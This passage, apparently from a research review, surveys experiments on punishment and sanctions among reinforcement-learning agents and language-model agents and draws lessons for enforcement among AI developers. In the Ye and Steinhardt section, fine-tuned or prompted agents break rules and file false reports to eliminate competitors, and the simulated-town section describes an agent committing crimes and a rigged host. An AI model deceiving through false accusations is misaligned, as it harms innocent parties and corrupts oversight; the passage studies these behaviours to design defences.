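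The researchers also tested agents one at a time. They copied an agent at some point in its training, put the copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent, and measured how long it took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent. The copy did not learn during the test, and no other agents could influence it. Agents trained with the arbitrary rule learned to punish marked agents sooner and were more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry. Again, agents that readily punished early in training tended to avoid the poison later.

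These correlations fit the practice explanation but don't establish it, since a population that happened to learn everything quickly would both punish early and avoid poison early. The comparison between sets of rules is better evidence because the researchers chose the rules. It shows that an extra rule helped, but not that the rule had to be arbitrary. A second useful rule might provide just as much practice and also prevent some harm. Köster and colleagues reply that useful rules are hard to invent because someone has to understand what causes the harm, whereas a group can make up arbitrary rules at any time.

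Köster and colleagues also varied the game to see when the arbitrary rule helped most. Its benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more berry colours and a longer delay before the poison took effect. But none of these trends was steady, and the benefit was largest with eight agents, the number in the original experiment. They measured the benefit over the same part of training in which they had first found it, so they could have missed one that came earlier or later in other versions.

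### Arbitrary rules as evidence of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had already argued that arbitrary rules can help a group, but for a different reason. The agents in their model know how to punish but are unsure how many others would.

The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, provide an example of arbitrary rules. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They attach only dark feathers, and they keep the arrows warm in smoke, which does not affect how the arrows fly. Others mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and uses bright feathers, and he does not socialize with the village.

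The model has groups of 100 members. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim, another is a bystander and an outsider has a chance to break a rule. The outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is useful, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. An arbitrary rule doesn't affect the victim's score. Punishers give up a small amount $c$ in every interaction to show that they are willing to punish. Any member can leave for good and receive nothing from then on.

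If $c$ is negligible, staying in the group is worthwhile when more than half of its members are punishers, so each member has to estimate the share of punishers. Suppose a member's estimate is 60%, but held with so little confidence that it has the weight of only two past observations, 1.2 of them of punishers. If the next bystander doesn't punish, the estimate falls to $1.2/3$, or 40%, and the member may leave a group in which 60% really are punishers. After 20 typical encounters, the estimate would have been close to the truth, but if every rule is useful, the member risks losing a point in half of those encounters.

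Arbitrary rules let members watch bystanders without that risk. In the model, these rules add interactions without replacing any that involve useful rules. If nine out of ten interactions concern arbitrary rules, a member sees ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise have seen one.

When punishers lose nothing by showing that they are willing to punish, more arbitrary rules are always better. Let $d$ be the proportion of interactions that concern arbitrary rules, and suppose a member watches $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions before deciding whether to stay. The expected number of those interactions that involve a useful rule is $\sqrt{1-d}$. If $d$ is 0.9999, the member sees 100 bystanders and has about a 1% chance of meeting a useful rule. As $d$ approaches 1, the member can learn the true share of punishers at almost no risk.

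Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. In one scenario, 60% of members were punishers, but everyone had lost confidence that so many were. When $c$ was small, about three-quarters of the groups with $d = 0.9$ survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules were more likely to collapse, and those that survived lost most of their members. In another scenario, only 40% were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many arbitrary rules collapsed within a few time steps, while groups with fewer lasted longer.

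The benefit disappears if members already know how many punishers there are or if $c$ is too large. If 60% of members are punishers, a member gains an average of 0.1 points from each interaction involving a useful rule, because it is the victim half the time and gains an average of 0.2 points when it is. With $d = 0.9$ and $c = 0.02$, a punisher gives up 0.2 points over the ten interactions it takes, on average, to get that 0.1-point gain. In simulations with confident members and this value of $c$, groups with many arbitrary rules collapsed quickly, while groups with few kept their members.

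This argument applies to AI developers better than the one about practice. A company doesn't need thousands of attempts to learn how to cancel a contract or make a complaint, but it doesn't know whether others would act against a serious breach. It could learn something from how they respond to breaches of a minor rule, such as a required format for incident reports. That evidence is useful only if those who enforce minor rules would also enforce major ones. This is true in the model, where punishers punish every breach, but a real supplier that complains about a badly formatted report might still be unwilling to cut off its largest customer.

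### When the group decides what is wrong

In both of these models, the researchers decided which acts were wrong. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the standard comes instead from the agents' own punishments.

Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, it either fires or holds back. Each agent receives a record of all such choices by everyone in the game, including what the potential shooter saw just beforehand. It uses this record to train a *classifier*, a separate neural network that estimates how likely the group is to punish what it sees in a given image. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that the shooter will fire, its error is

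$$-\log p \ \text{ if the shooter fires, and } \ -\log(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the error is about 0.1 if the shooter fires and 2.3 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average error.

The classifier then affects the agent's own reward. An agent that hits someone receives a bonus $\alpha$ if its classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5, and loses $\beta$ if the probability is lower. An agent that does not fire gets neither the bonus nor the penalty. Vinitsky and colleagues made the penalty twice the bonus ($\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$ in one game, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ in the other). An agent therefore has a reason to punish whatever the group tends to punish, whether or not the behaviour does any harm.

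Unlike agents with inequity aversion, which need to know what everyone else earns, these agents need to know only who punished whom. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to traffic, where drivers can't see one another's goals or satisfaction but can all hear a horn. Similarly, AI companies keep much of their performance data secret, but they can all see a lawsuit or a public refusal to deal with a company.

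### Choosing a crop

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where berries can grow. Each place holds a red, green or blue plant, and an agent can replant it in another colour. Plants of a given colour produce berries faster if there are more of them, so a field of a single colour yields berries three times as fast as one split evenly among the three. Every berry is worth 1 point, except that half the agents get 2 for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one, so no agent prefers blue.

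The agents have to settle on a colour, and each would rather eat than replant. To make their behaviour visible, the program gives every agent the colour it last planted. An agent that eats without planting tends to turn grey, so grey agents are usually free riders.

In this game, the beam's first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. The shooter loses no points apart from any penalty from its own classifier, and it may gain berries by getting a competitor out of the way.

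Vinitsky and colleagues ran this game 20 times. With the classifier and bonus, the most common colour made up more than half of the field on average, and the group earned more than it did with ordinary learners, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. They also ran a modified Cleanup ten times, with two kinds of waste. Agents that clean both kinds equally get no extra apples, so they have to choose one kind and get enough others to clean it. With the classifier, the groups concentrated on one kind and earned considerably more.

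The agents' higher earnings must have come from a change in whom they hit rather than from firing less, because the number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Cleanup. In Allelopathic Harvest, the classifier increased an agent's risk of being hit for free riding, or for planting the second most common colour, relative to its risk for planting the dominant one. This gave agents a reason to plant the dominant colour.

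Some runs settled on blue, the crop that nobody preferred. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early while punishing free riders, the classifiers learn that blue planters are rarely punished. The bonus then encourages everyone to keep sparing them, and more agents plant blue. This illustrates, among learning agents, Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior.

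A group might stay with blue partly because it earns more than twice as many points from a blue field as from an evenly mixed one. If agents eat whatever ripens, a berry from the mixed field is worth 1.33 points on average and a blue one is worth 1, but the blue field produces three times as many berries. The group would earn 50% more from an all-red or all-green field than from a blue one, but no agent can make that change alone. A single red plant in a blue field produces hardly any berries, and whoever planted it is more likely to be hit.

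### Private punishments and changing standards

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested variations of their design in the modified Cleanup. When agents learned only from the punishments they saw themselves, the group still earned more than ordinary learners but less than it did with a public record. Each agent had far fewer examples to learn from, so it probably learned less accurately what the group punished. Making the bonus and penalty equal, at 0.9 each, lowered earnings slightly.

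In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps, which froze each agent's view of what the group disapproved of. Letting the classifiers keep learning did much more damage than the previous change. The group's earnings rose sharply early in training and then quickly declined.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but they offer two explanations. The first is that agents still occasionally fire at random. If free riding disappears before these random shots do, most of the remaining punishments hit cooperators, and the classifiers learn that the group punishes cooperation. The second is that the classifiers may forget that free riding is punished. Once no one free rides, they get no new examples of it being punished, and free riding can then return unpunished.

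In both explanations, punishment becomes so effective that it undermines itself. Freezing the standard prevents this, but it can equally preserve a standard that favours blue berries. The researchers chose when to freeze it based on the classifiers' accuracy in trial runs, so these groups did not develop their rules entirely on their own.

### When punishing pays and when it doesn't

In both games, either points or the bonus gave agents an incentive to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested how much that incentive matters. Their populations of five agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and can punish after every round. Partners stay together for an episode of ten rounds, and training lasts 2,000 episodes.

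Punishing takes 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target has just defected, the punisher gets back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. An agent that punishes a cooperator gets nothing back and loses the full 10.

Every agent also has a public reputation, which rises by 1 when the agent cooperates and by 2 when it punishes a defector, and falls by 1 when it defects and by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. In some populations, agents could choose their partners by reputation, and popular agents played more rounds. Researchers have often suggested that a good reputation could make up for what punishers give up.

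Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each version of their experiment 20 times. When punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3 points, the agents stopped punishing and every type of population ended up defecting, including those in which agents could choose their partners. When punishing brought a net gain of 2 points, cooperation spread in every type.

This may be partly because agents did not value punishers much as partners. Even in the version where punishing benefited the punisher, they learned to choose cooperators almost every time but showed no general preference for agents that punished. Defection spread when agents saw reputations while deciding whom to punish. They did better when they judged the target only by what it had just done.

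In the successful version, agents gained reward by punishing defectors but lost much more if they punished cooperators by mistake. By the same calculation as for the berries, punishing increased an agent's reward only if more than $10/12$, or 83%, of its targets were defectors.

### Direct and third-party punishment

With the profitable version, Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment by an agent's partner, third-party punishment by randomly chosen agents, and the two together.

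| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation at the end | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Spread of cooperation | Slow, then sudden | Fast | Fastest |
| Total reward at the end | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Punishment of cooperators | Common early on, then almost none | Less common early on, but never eliminated | Never eliminated |

Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators at first, which gave no one a reason to cooperate. Defection stayed high for about 350 episodes, but with so many defectors, the agents had many chances to learn which punishments increased their reward. They learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation then rose quickly. As defectors became scarce, agents punished less often, which eased the pressure on the remaining defectors. When agents could also choose their partners, about a tenth of the population was still defecting at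 the end.

Third-party punishers were more accurate at the start, and cooperation spread sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents then met too few defectors for all of them to learn to punish only defectors, so some kept punishing cooperators. Each of these mistakes took 13 points from the group, 10 of them from the punisher. With both kinds of punishment, agents had twice as many chances to make these mistakes, and the group earned the least although it cooperated the most.

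A high rate of cooperation can therefore hide considerable waste. Judging an AI safety agreement only by how many developers comply would miss the losses of compliant developers whom others wrongly punished.

The arrangements differed in more than who punished, which weakens the comparison. Agents under third-party punishment could see their partner's reputation when deciding whether to cooperate, but agents under direct punishment could not. Dasgupta and Musolesi deliberately gave each arrangement the information that had worked best for it in earlier tests. However, the results were similar in populations of up to 30 agents.

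The agents also could not retaliate, because an agent deciding whether to punish knew only how the two players had acted in the latest game, not who had punished it before. Direct punishment might do worse if agents could remember who had punished them, since people in Nikiforakis's experiment often retaliated when they had that information.

### Who sets the price

The effect of punishment in these games depends heavily on how it changes the punisher's score. In the table, a hit is correct if it lands on an agent that broke the rule, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues treat it as correct if it matches the shooter's prediction of what the group would punish.

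| Study | Punisher after a correct hit | Punisher after a wrong hit | Target | Who decides what is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | −1 | −1 | −50 | No one |
| Köster and colleagues | +15 | −20 | −35 | The program |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | +0.2 or +1 | −0.4 or −2 | Frozen for 25 steps; a second hit takes 10 points | The group's past punishments |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, punishing at a loss | −3 | −10 | −3 | The program |
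| Dasgupta and Musolesi, punishing at a profit | +2 | −10 | −3 | The program |

The designers chose all these numbers, and in most games with a rule, they also decided what counts as breaking it. Changing the punisher's reward by 5 points was enough to move Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations from defection to cooperation. The successes therefore show that agents can learn to punish well when something reliably rewards accurate punishment and penalizes mistakes.

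AI developers have no program that penalises them for punishing the wrong target, and a company can profit from shutting out any rival, careful or reckless. The berry game would create a similar incentive if it awarded 15 points for every hit. The agents would then have no reason to learn to spare unmarked neighbours, which was the first thing they learned when hitting one lost them 20 points.

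## Sanctioning among language-model agents

A learning agent in Harvest starts by firing its beam at random and needs many episodes to learn what firing it achieves. A language model receives the rules of a game as text, usually including how much a punishment takes from its target, so it can punish deliberately from the first round. It has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions. In most of the experiments below, it does no further reinforcement learning during play. A program sends it a description of the situation and a record of recent rounds, and the model replies with a move.

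Language-model agents enter these games with existing tendencies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used with students. Models trained to follow instructions made larger first contributions than models trained only to predict text. Without punishment, people's contributions fall from round to round, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Even when the prompt included a notice that the round was the last, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one setting. These tendencies differ between models, so a result for one may not hold for another.

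### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. Agents in the sanctioning group get 20 more tokens to spend on sanctions. Each token buys either a reward of 1 token or a punishment that takes 3 tokens from the target.

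If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. The other six can cancel that gain by each spending one token on punishment.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 50 | 0% |
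| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 8 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 60 | 69.3% |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode (contributed 5 tokens or fewer) in more than half of their decisions. One explanation generated by o1-mini was that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so giving nothing would maximize its payoff. This is correct for a selfish player in that group. The medium-effort o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group but kept contributing around half its tokens, so the chance to punish did not by itself bring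 high contributions.

The most cooperative models hardly punished anyone. People in the original experiment used about 166 punishments for every 100 rewards, whereas Llama 3.3 70B used 6. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens, so rewarding is less harmful to the group's total earnings. But a group that only rewards can deter free riding only by withholding rewards, and a free rider would have to miss out on about 16 tokens of rewards a round before it did worse than by contributing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. The agents also chose their own groups, so agents already inclined to contribute may have joined the same ones.

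The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the budget allowed only one run each for o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-round social dilemmas whether or not they reason first, so later results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish.

### Punishment without a gain in cooperation

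Teo also gave the Qwen models the punishment stage from Herrmann and colleagues' game. In the table, the targeting slope is the additional punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means the group punished high contributors more. The retaliation correlation is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

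| Qwen 2.5 model (parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Targeting slope | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
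| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size, whereas it raises them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison. Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

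Revenge is the leading explanation for antisocial punishment among people, but Teo found almost no link between being punished and punishing. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished, though the 7-billion model punished low contributors more in that round. A simpler reason for the missing link is that the punishment prompt, as Teo prints it, lists only the current round's contributions. An agent deciding whom to punish therefore sees no record of having been punished, so retaliation would be surprising.

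Teo cautions that the targeting slope needs replication because it changes direction between sizes and varies considerably with the wording. Teo also notes that the program recorded a punishment of zero when it could not find a number in a model's reply, so the measured amount of punishment is a lower bound. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, though replies lost at random would tend to pull both towards zero. The results also come from a single family of small, old models.

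Newer models have trouble learning from sanctions when nobody tells them the rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places a model in a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that enforces a hidden, arbitrary rule. Anyone who breaks the rule is marked with a red cross visible to everyone. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule and must then follow it in new situations. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models. The best of the seven finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of test episodes.

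The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned. Sanctioning one offender would therefore do little to teach the others the rule. This matters less among AI developers, whose rules would be in writing.

### Voting on limits and on removals

Most of these games give the agents exact payoffs, and a model may recognize a standard game from its training data. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) hides the payoffs to prevent this. Its agents fish from a shared stock, eat a fixed amount each round and must infer from experience how harvesting affects the stock and their wealth. After seeing what a few others did, an agent may give up some of its wealth to punish one of them. Each agent then proposes a rule in plain language, and the group votes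 on which to adopt. A run ends when the stock falls too low, when the first agent starves or after 50 rounds.

Where fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than groups of any other model. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Where fish grew back slowly, these three models did better if they started with altruistic beliefs, such as wanting to preserve the lake for future generations. Groups of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B collapsed early whatever beliefs they started with. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success is another exception to the pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

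Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the game for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from more successful members lasted 16 rounds on average. Adding learning alone raised this only to 18, while adding the vote alone raised it to 27. The vote helped GPT-4o least. With the vote alone, its groups lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models.

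These comparisons do not show whether punishment helped the language models, because every version included it. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only for simple rule-based agents, whose stock collapsed faster without it.

Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents permanently expel one another. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. They write laws as short programs that can cap catches, fine those who take too much, share out savings or expel a member. The agents see a test run of each proposed law before they vote, and a majority enacts it. Rehm tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3.

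When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with law-making lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it, although this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, where the lake eventually yields 28 fish a round, enough for four agents, law-making raised the share only from zero to 2.5%.

The agents proposed laws that might have saved four of them. Of 2,171 proposals, 17% would have removed a member identified in the test run, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposals to cap catches. Self-interest partly explains the low pass rate. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the test run identified another agent, and 3% of the time when it identified Qwen's own agent.

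Rehm then put different versions of one removal law to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time when the test run named someone to be removed at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the test run named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it. Rehm also added notes to the ballot. A note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive cut it by 10.

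Many of these removals were meant to save food, not to punish an offence. They are still relevant to exclusion as a sanction, because they suggest that a group will accept a penalty more readily before anyone knows who will receive it. AI developers might likewise find it easier to agree on penalties before any of them has broken a rule. But the program in Rehm's game carries out every law automatically, whereas companies that had agreed to cut off an offender would have to do it themselves, knowing which company it was.

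Extended reasoning raised survival in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every successful group that used it had removed members. Starting each group with 100 fish in a common treasury had the same effect on survival, but these groups succeeded almost entirely by sharing and rarely removed anyone.

### False accusations

An agent can also punish a rival through a third party. In Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report one another to the platform they share, which removes any agent they report. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the game. The accuser loses nothing by reporting, even when it falsely reports an agent that follows the rules, which is a form of antisocial punishment.

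Ye and Steinhardt built three environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. They must follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, which ban deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** The same numbers of agents compete in pairs to answer a user's request, and the one that more simulated users prefer gets a point. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
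- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that overfishing can ruin. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Half the agents in each group are good and half are bad, and all run on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on harmful advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The good agents had the same amount of extra training on sound advice and secure code. None of the training material mentioned the three environments or the reporting system, and the prompts told every agent to follow the rules.

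The bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed mostly false reports, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that a report was a way to get rid of a competitor. GPT-OSS-120B, fine-tuned in the same way, also filed mostly false reports in these two environments. More training on the harmful material led to more false reports, but having more competitors did not.

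In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and the platform removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what an accuser gains. A marketing agent competes for votes with both honest and dishonest rivals, so it benefits from the removal of either. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, including other rule-breakers. An accuser therefore gains most from the removal of the agent taking the most fish, which is usually breaking the rules.

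This protection depends on accusers responding to their own interests. Ye and Steinhardt also made bad agents by prompting alone, instructing them to win at all costs. In the fishery, these agents filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned ones. They removed so many other agents that the group collapsed within three rounds, before the state of the fish stock mattered.

AI developers compete for customers but also share the danger from a reckless company, so one developer could accuse another to weaken a rival or to reduce that danger. The stronger motive will differ from company to company, and a regulator that receives an accusation cannot easily tell which it is.

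### Scoring the accusers

The simplest remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the checker because a larger one would be too expensive to run on every report. Checking helped, but an agent whose report was rejected could file another in the next round. Removing every agent that files a rejected report prevents this, but it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate reports the checker rejects.

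Their preferred remedy gives each agent a reliability score. If $v$ of its reports have passed the check and $f$ have failed, the basic version of the score is

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports someone, the platform adds the reporter's score to the accused's suspicion total. It checks the case only when that total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough. An agent with a poor record must report the same target repeatedly or have others report it too.

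An agent can exploit the basic version by mixing true reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each failed report count for more than the last. The first counts as $k$ failures, the second as $2k$, the third as $3k$ and so on, which gives

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,f(f+1)/2}.$$

With $k = 3$, for example, the two versions compare as follows:

| Reports so far | Basic score | Score with escalating penalties |
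|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 true, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 20 true, 20 false | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Under the basic version, an agent that lies half the time can keep a score of about a half indefinitely, but with escalating penalties the platform soon ignores it. Filing a false report never removes an agent from the game, so a good agent can make a mistake and keep playing.

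To compare the remedies, Ye and Steinhardt tracked what share of rule-breakers and what share of rule-abiding agents each one removed over time. They combined the two shares into a single number, which is 1 if the platform does no better than removing agents at random and higher if it mostly removes rule-breakers. The table gives the results for fine-tuned bad agents and for agents explicitly prompted to misuse the reporting system.

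| Remedy | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to misuse | Chatbots, told to misuse | Fishery, told to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
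| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false accusers works best against agents that lie constantly, because their false accusations soon get them removed. Among the fine-tuned chatbots, this method did worse than chance. The score with escalating penalties ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and its lowest result was 1.77. In eight of the twelve, it also needed less checking than the method that checks every report. It would be the best choice for a platform that does not know what kind of liars it faces.

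The remedy depends on a central platform that can check reports and remove agents, so peers only supply accusations. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might learn to fool the checker. Scores are also more useful on a busy platform than in an industry with a handful of companies. If a regulator hears one accusation a year, it cannot tell a habitual liar from a company that made an honest mistake, because each has one failed report and the same score.

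### Contracts and mediators

Sanctions come after the harm, whereas contracts and mediators change the game before anyone moves. Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with two older ways of sustaining cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose past behaviour is visible.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a contract works. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players agree beforehand that a lone defector will pay the other 2 points. Each player then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The payment works like a fine that is always imposed, and it meets the deterrence condition because the 2-point penalty is larger than the 1-point gain from defecting. Unlike a hit from Harvest's fining beam, the payment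 destroys no points, because the victim receives them.

With a mediator, each player can delegate its decision to a program whose plan everyone knows. Suppose the program cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and two players that delegate get 2 points each. The signers in Han and colleagues' AI race protect themselves in the same way by playing safe only when the rival has also signed.

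Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four such dilemmas and found that contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. The Gemini 3 models performed best overall. Cooperation that depended on repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing. When the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, cooperation under these arrangements increased, so it did not depend on having generous models in the population.

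CoopEval did not include costly punishment, but the marketplace experiment in Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) did. Each agent produces one good and needs two others, and the prompt tells it to care only about its own total. According to the summary in Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin's *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

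Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared versions of a simulated town of ten agents, all using Grok 4.20 without reasoning. The agents could work, talk and vote, and they could also intimidate, punch or rob one another or burn down buildings. In one version, the program blocked every attempted crime. In two others, it let crimes happen, and victims or witnesses could report them. Reports led to a sanction 42% of the time in the version that relied on witnesses, compared with 92% in the version that kept a reliable record of every act.

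Agents committed 154 crimes with witnesses and 118 with the record. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of them and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. A sanctioned agent typically committed another crime within one hour of game time.

This does not show that language models ignore punishment, because Anchor's character description told it to stir up conflict and the sanctions were too unlikely to deter an agent that compared the expected loss with the gain. An act of intimidation gained the offender about 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, so the chance of a sanction had to exceed 38% to make the act a losing choice. But agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected loss was about 69 points with the record and about 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain.

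The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the condition with witnesses and 11 in the condition with the record. In the record condition, the prompt told them that a reported crime is always proven, so either the proof itself or being told about it could explain the difference. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these as retribution, but Anchor attacked so often that some may have been coincidence.

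Contracts and mediators depend on whoever runs them. In a last experiment, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which hosted the platform that blocked crimes and judged reports. When the host ran it honestly, no crimes occurred. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed the host to cheat. It let 71 crimes by its own side go ahead, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents. The researchers programmed the cheating, so these totals show how much harm a dishonest host can do, not how often a host would be dishonest. The researchers also have an interest in the result, because they designed the alternative system they recommend.

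A group of AI developers that let one member audit the others would take a similar risk. The agents in the town did not protect themselves from it. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded. The rules allowed them to propose removing a member of the cheating organization, but no agent did.

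## Sanctions by governments: export controls, fines and market bans

The dishonest host in the simulated town kept its power because no one had authority over it. AI companies are subject to governments, which can cut off their supply of chips, fine them, bar them from a market or stop buying from them.

| Instrument | Who can use it | Against whom | How fast it acts | What the user gives up | Can it be reversed? |
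|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Countries that control the supply of chips, above all the US | Foreign developers | New sales stop within days or months, but installed chips keep running | Sales by its own chip and cloud companies | Yes, but customers may have switched to other chips |
| Fines | The European Commission, US states | Any developer doing business there | Months or years | Staff time and legal fees | Yes, on appeal |
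| Market bans | Regulators of a market the developer needs | Any developer selling there | Days, once ordered | Its own people lose the product | Yes |
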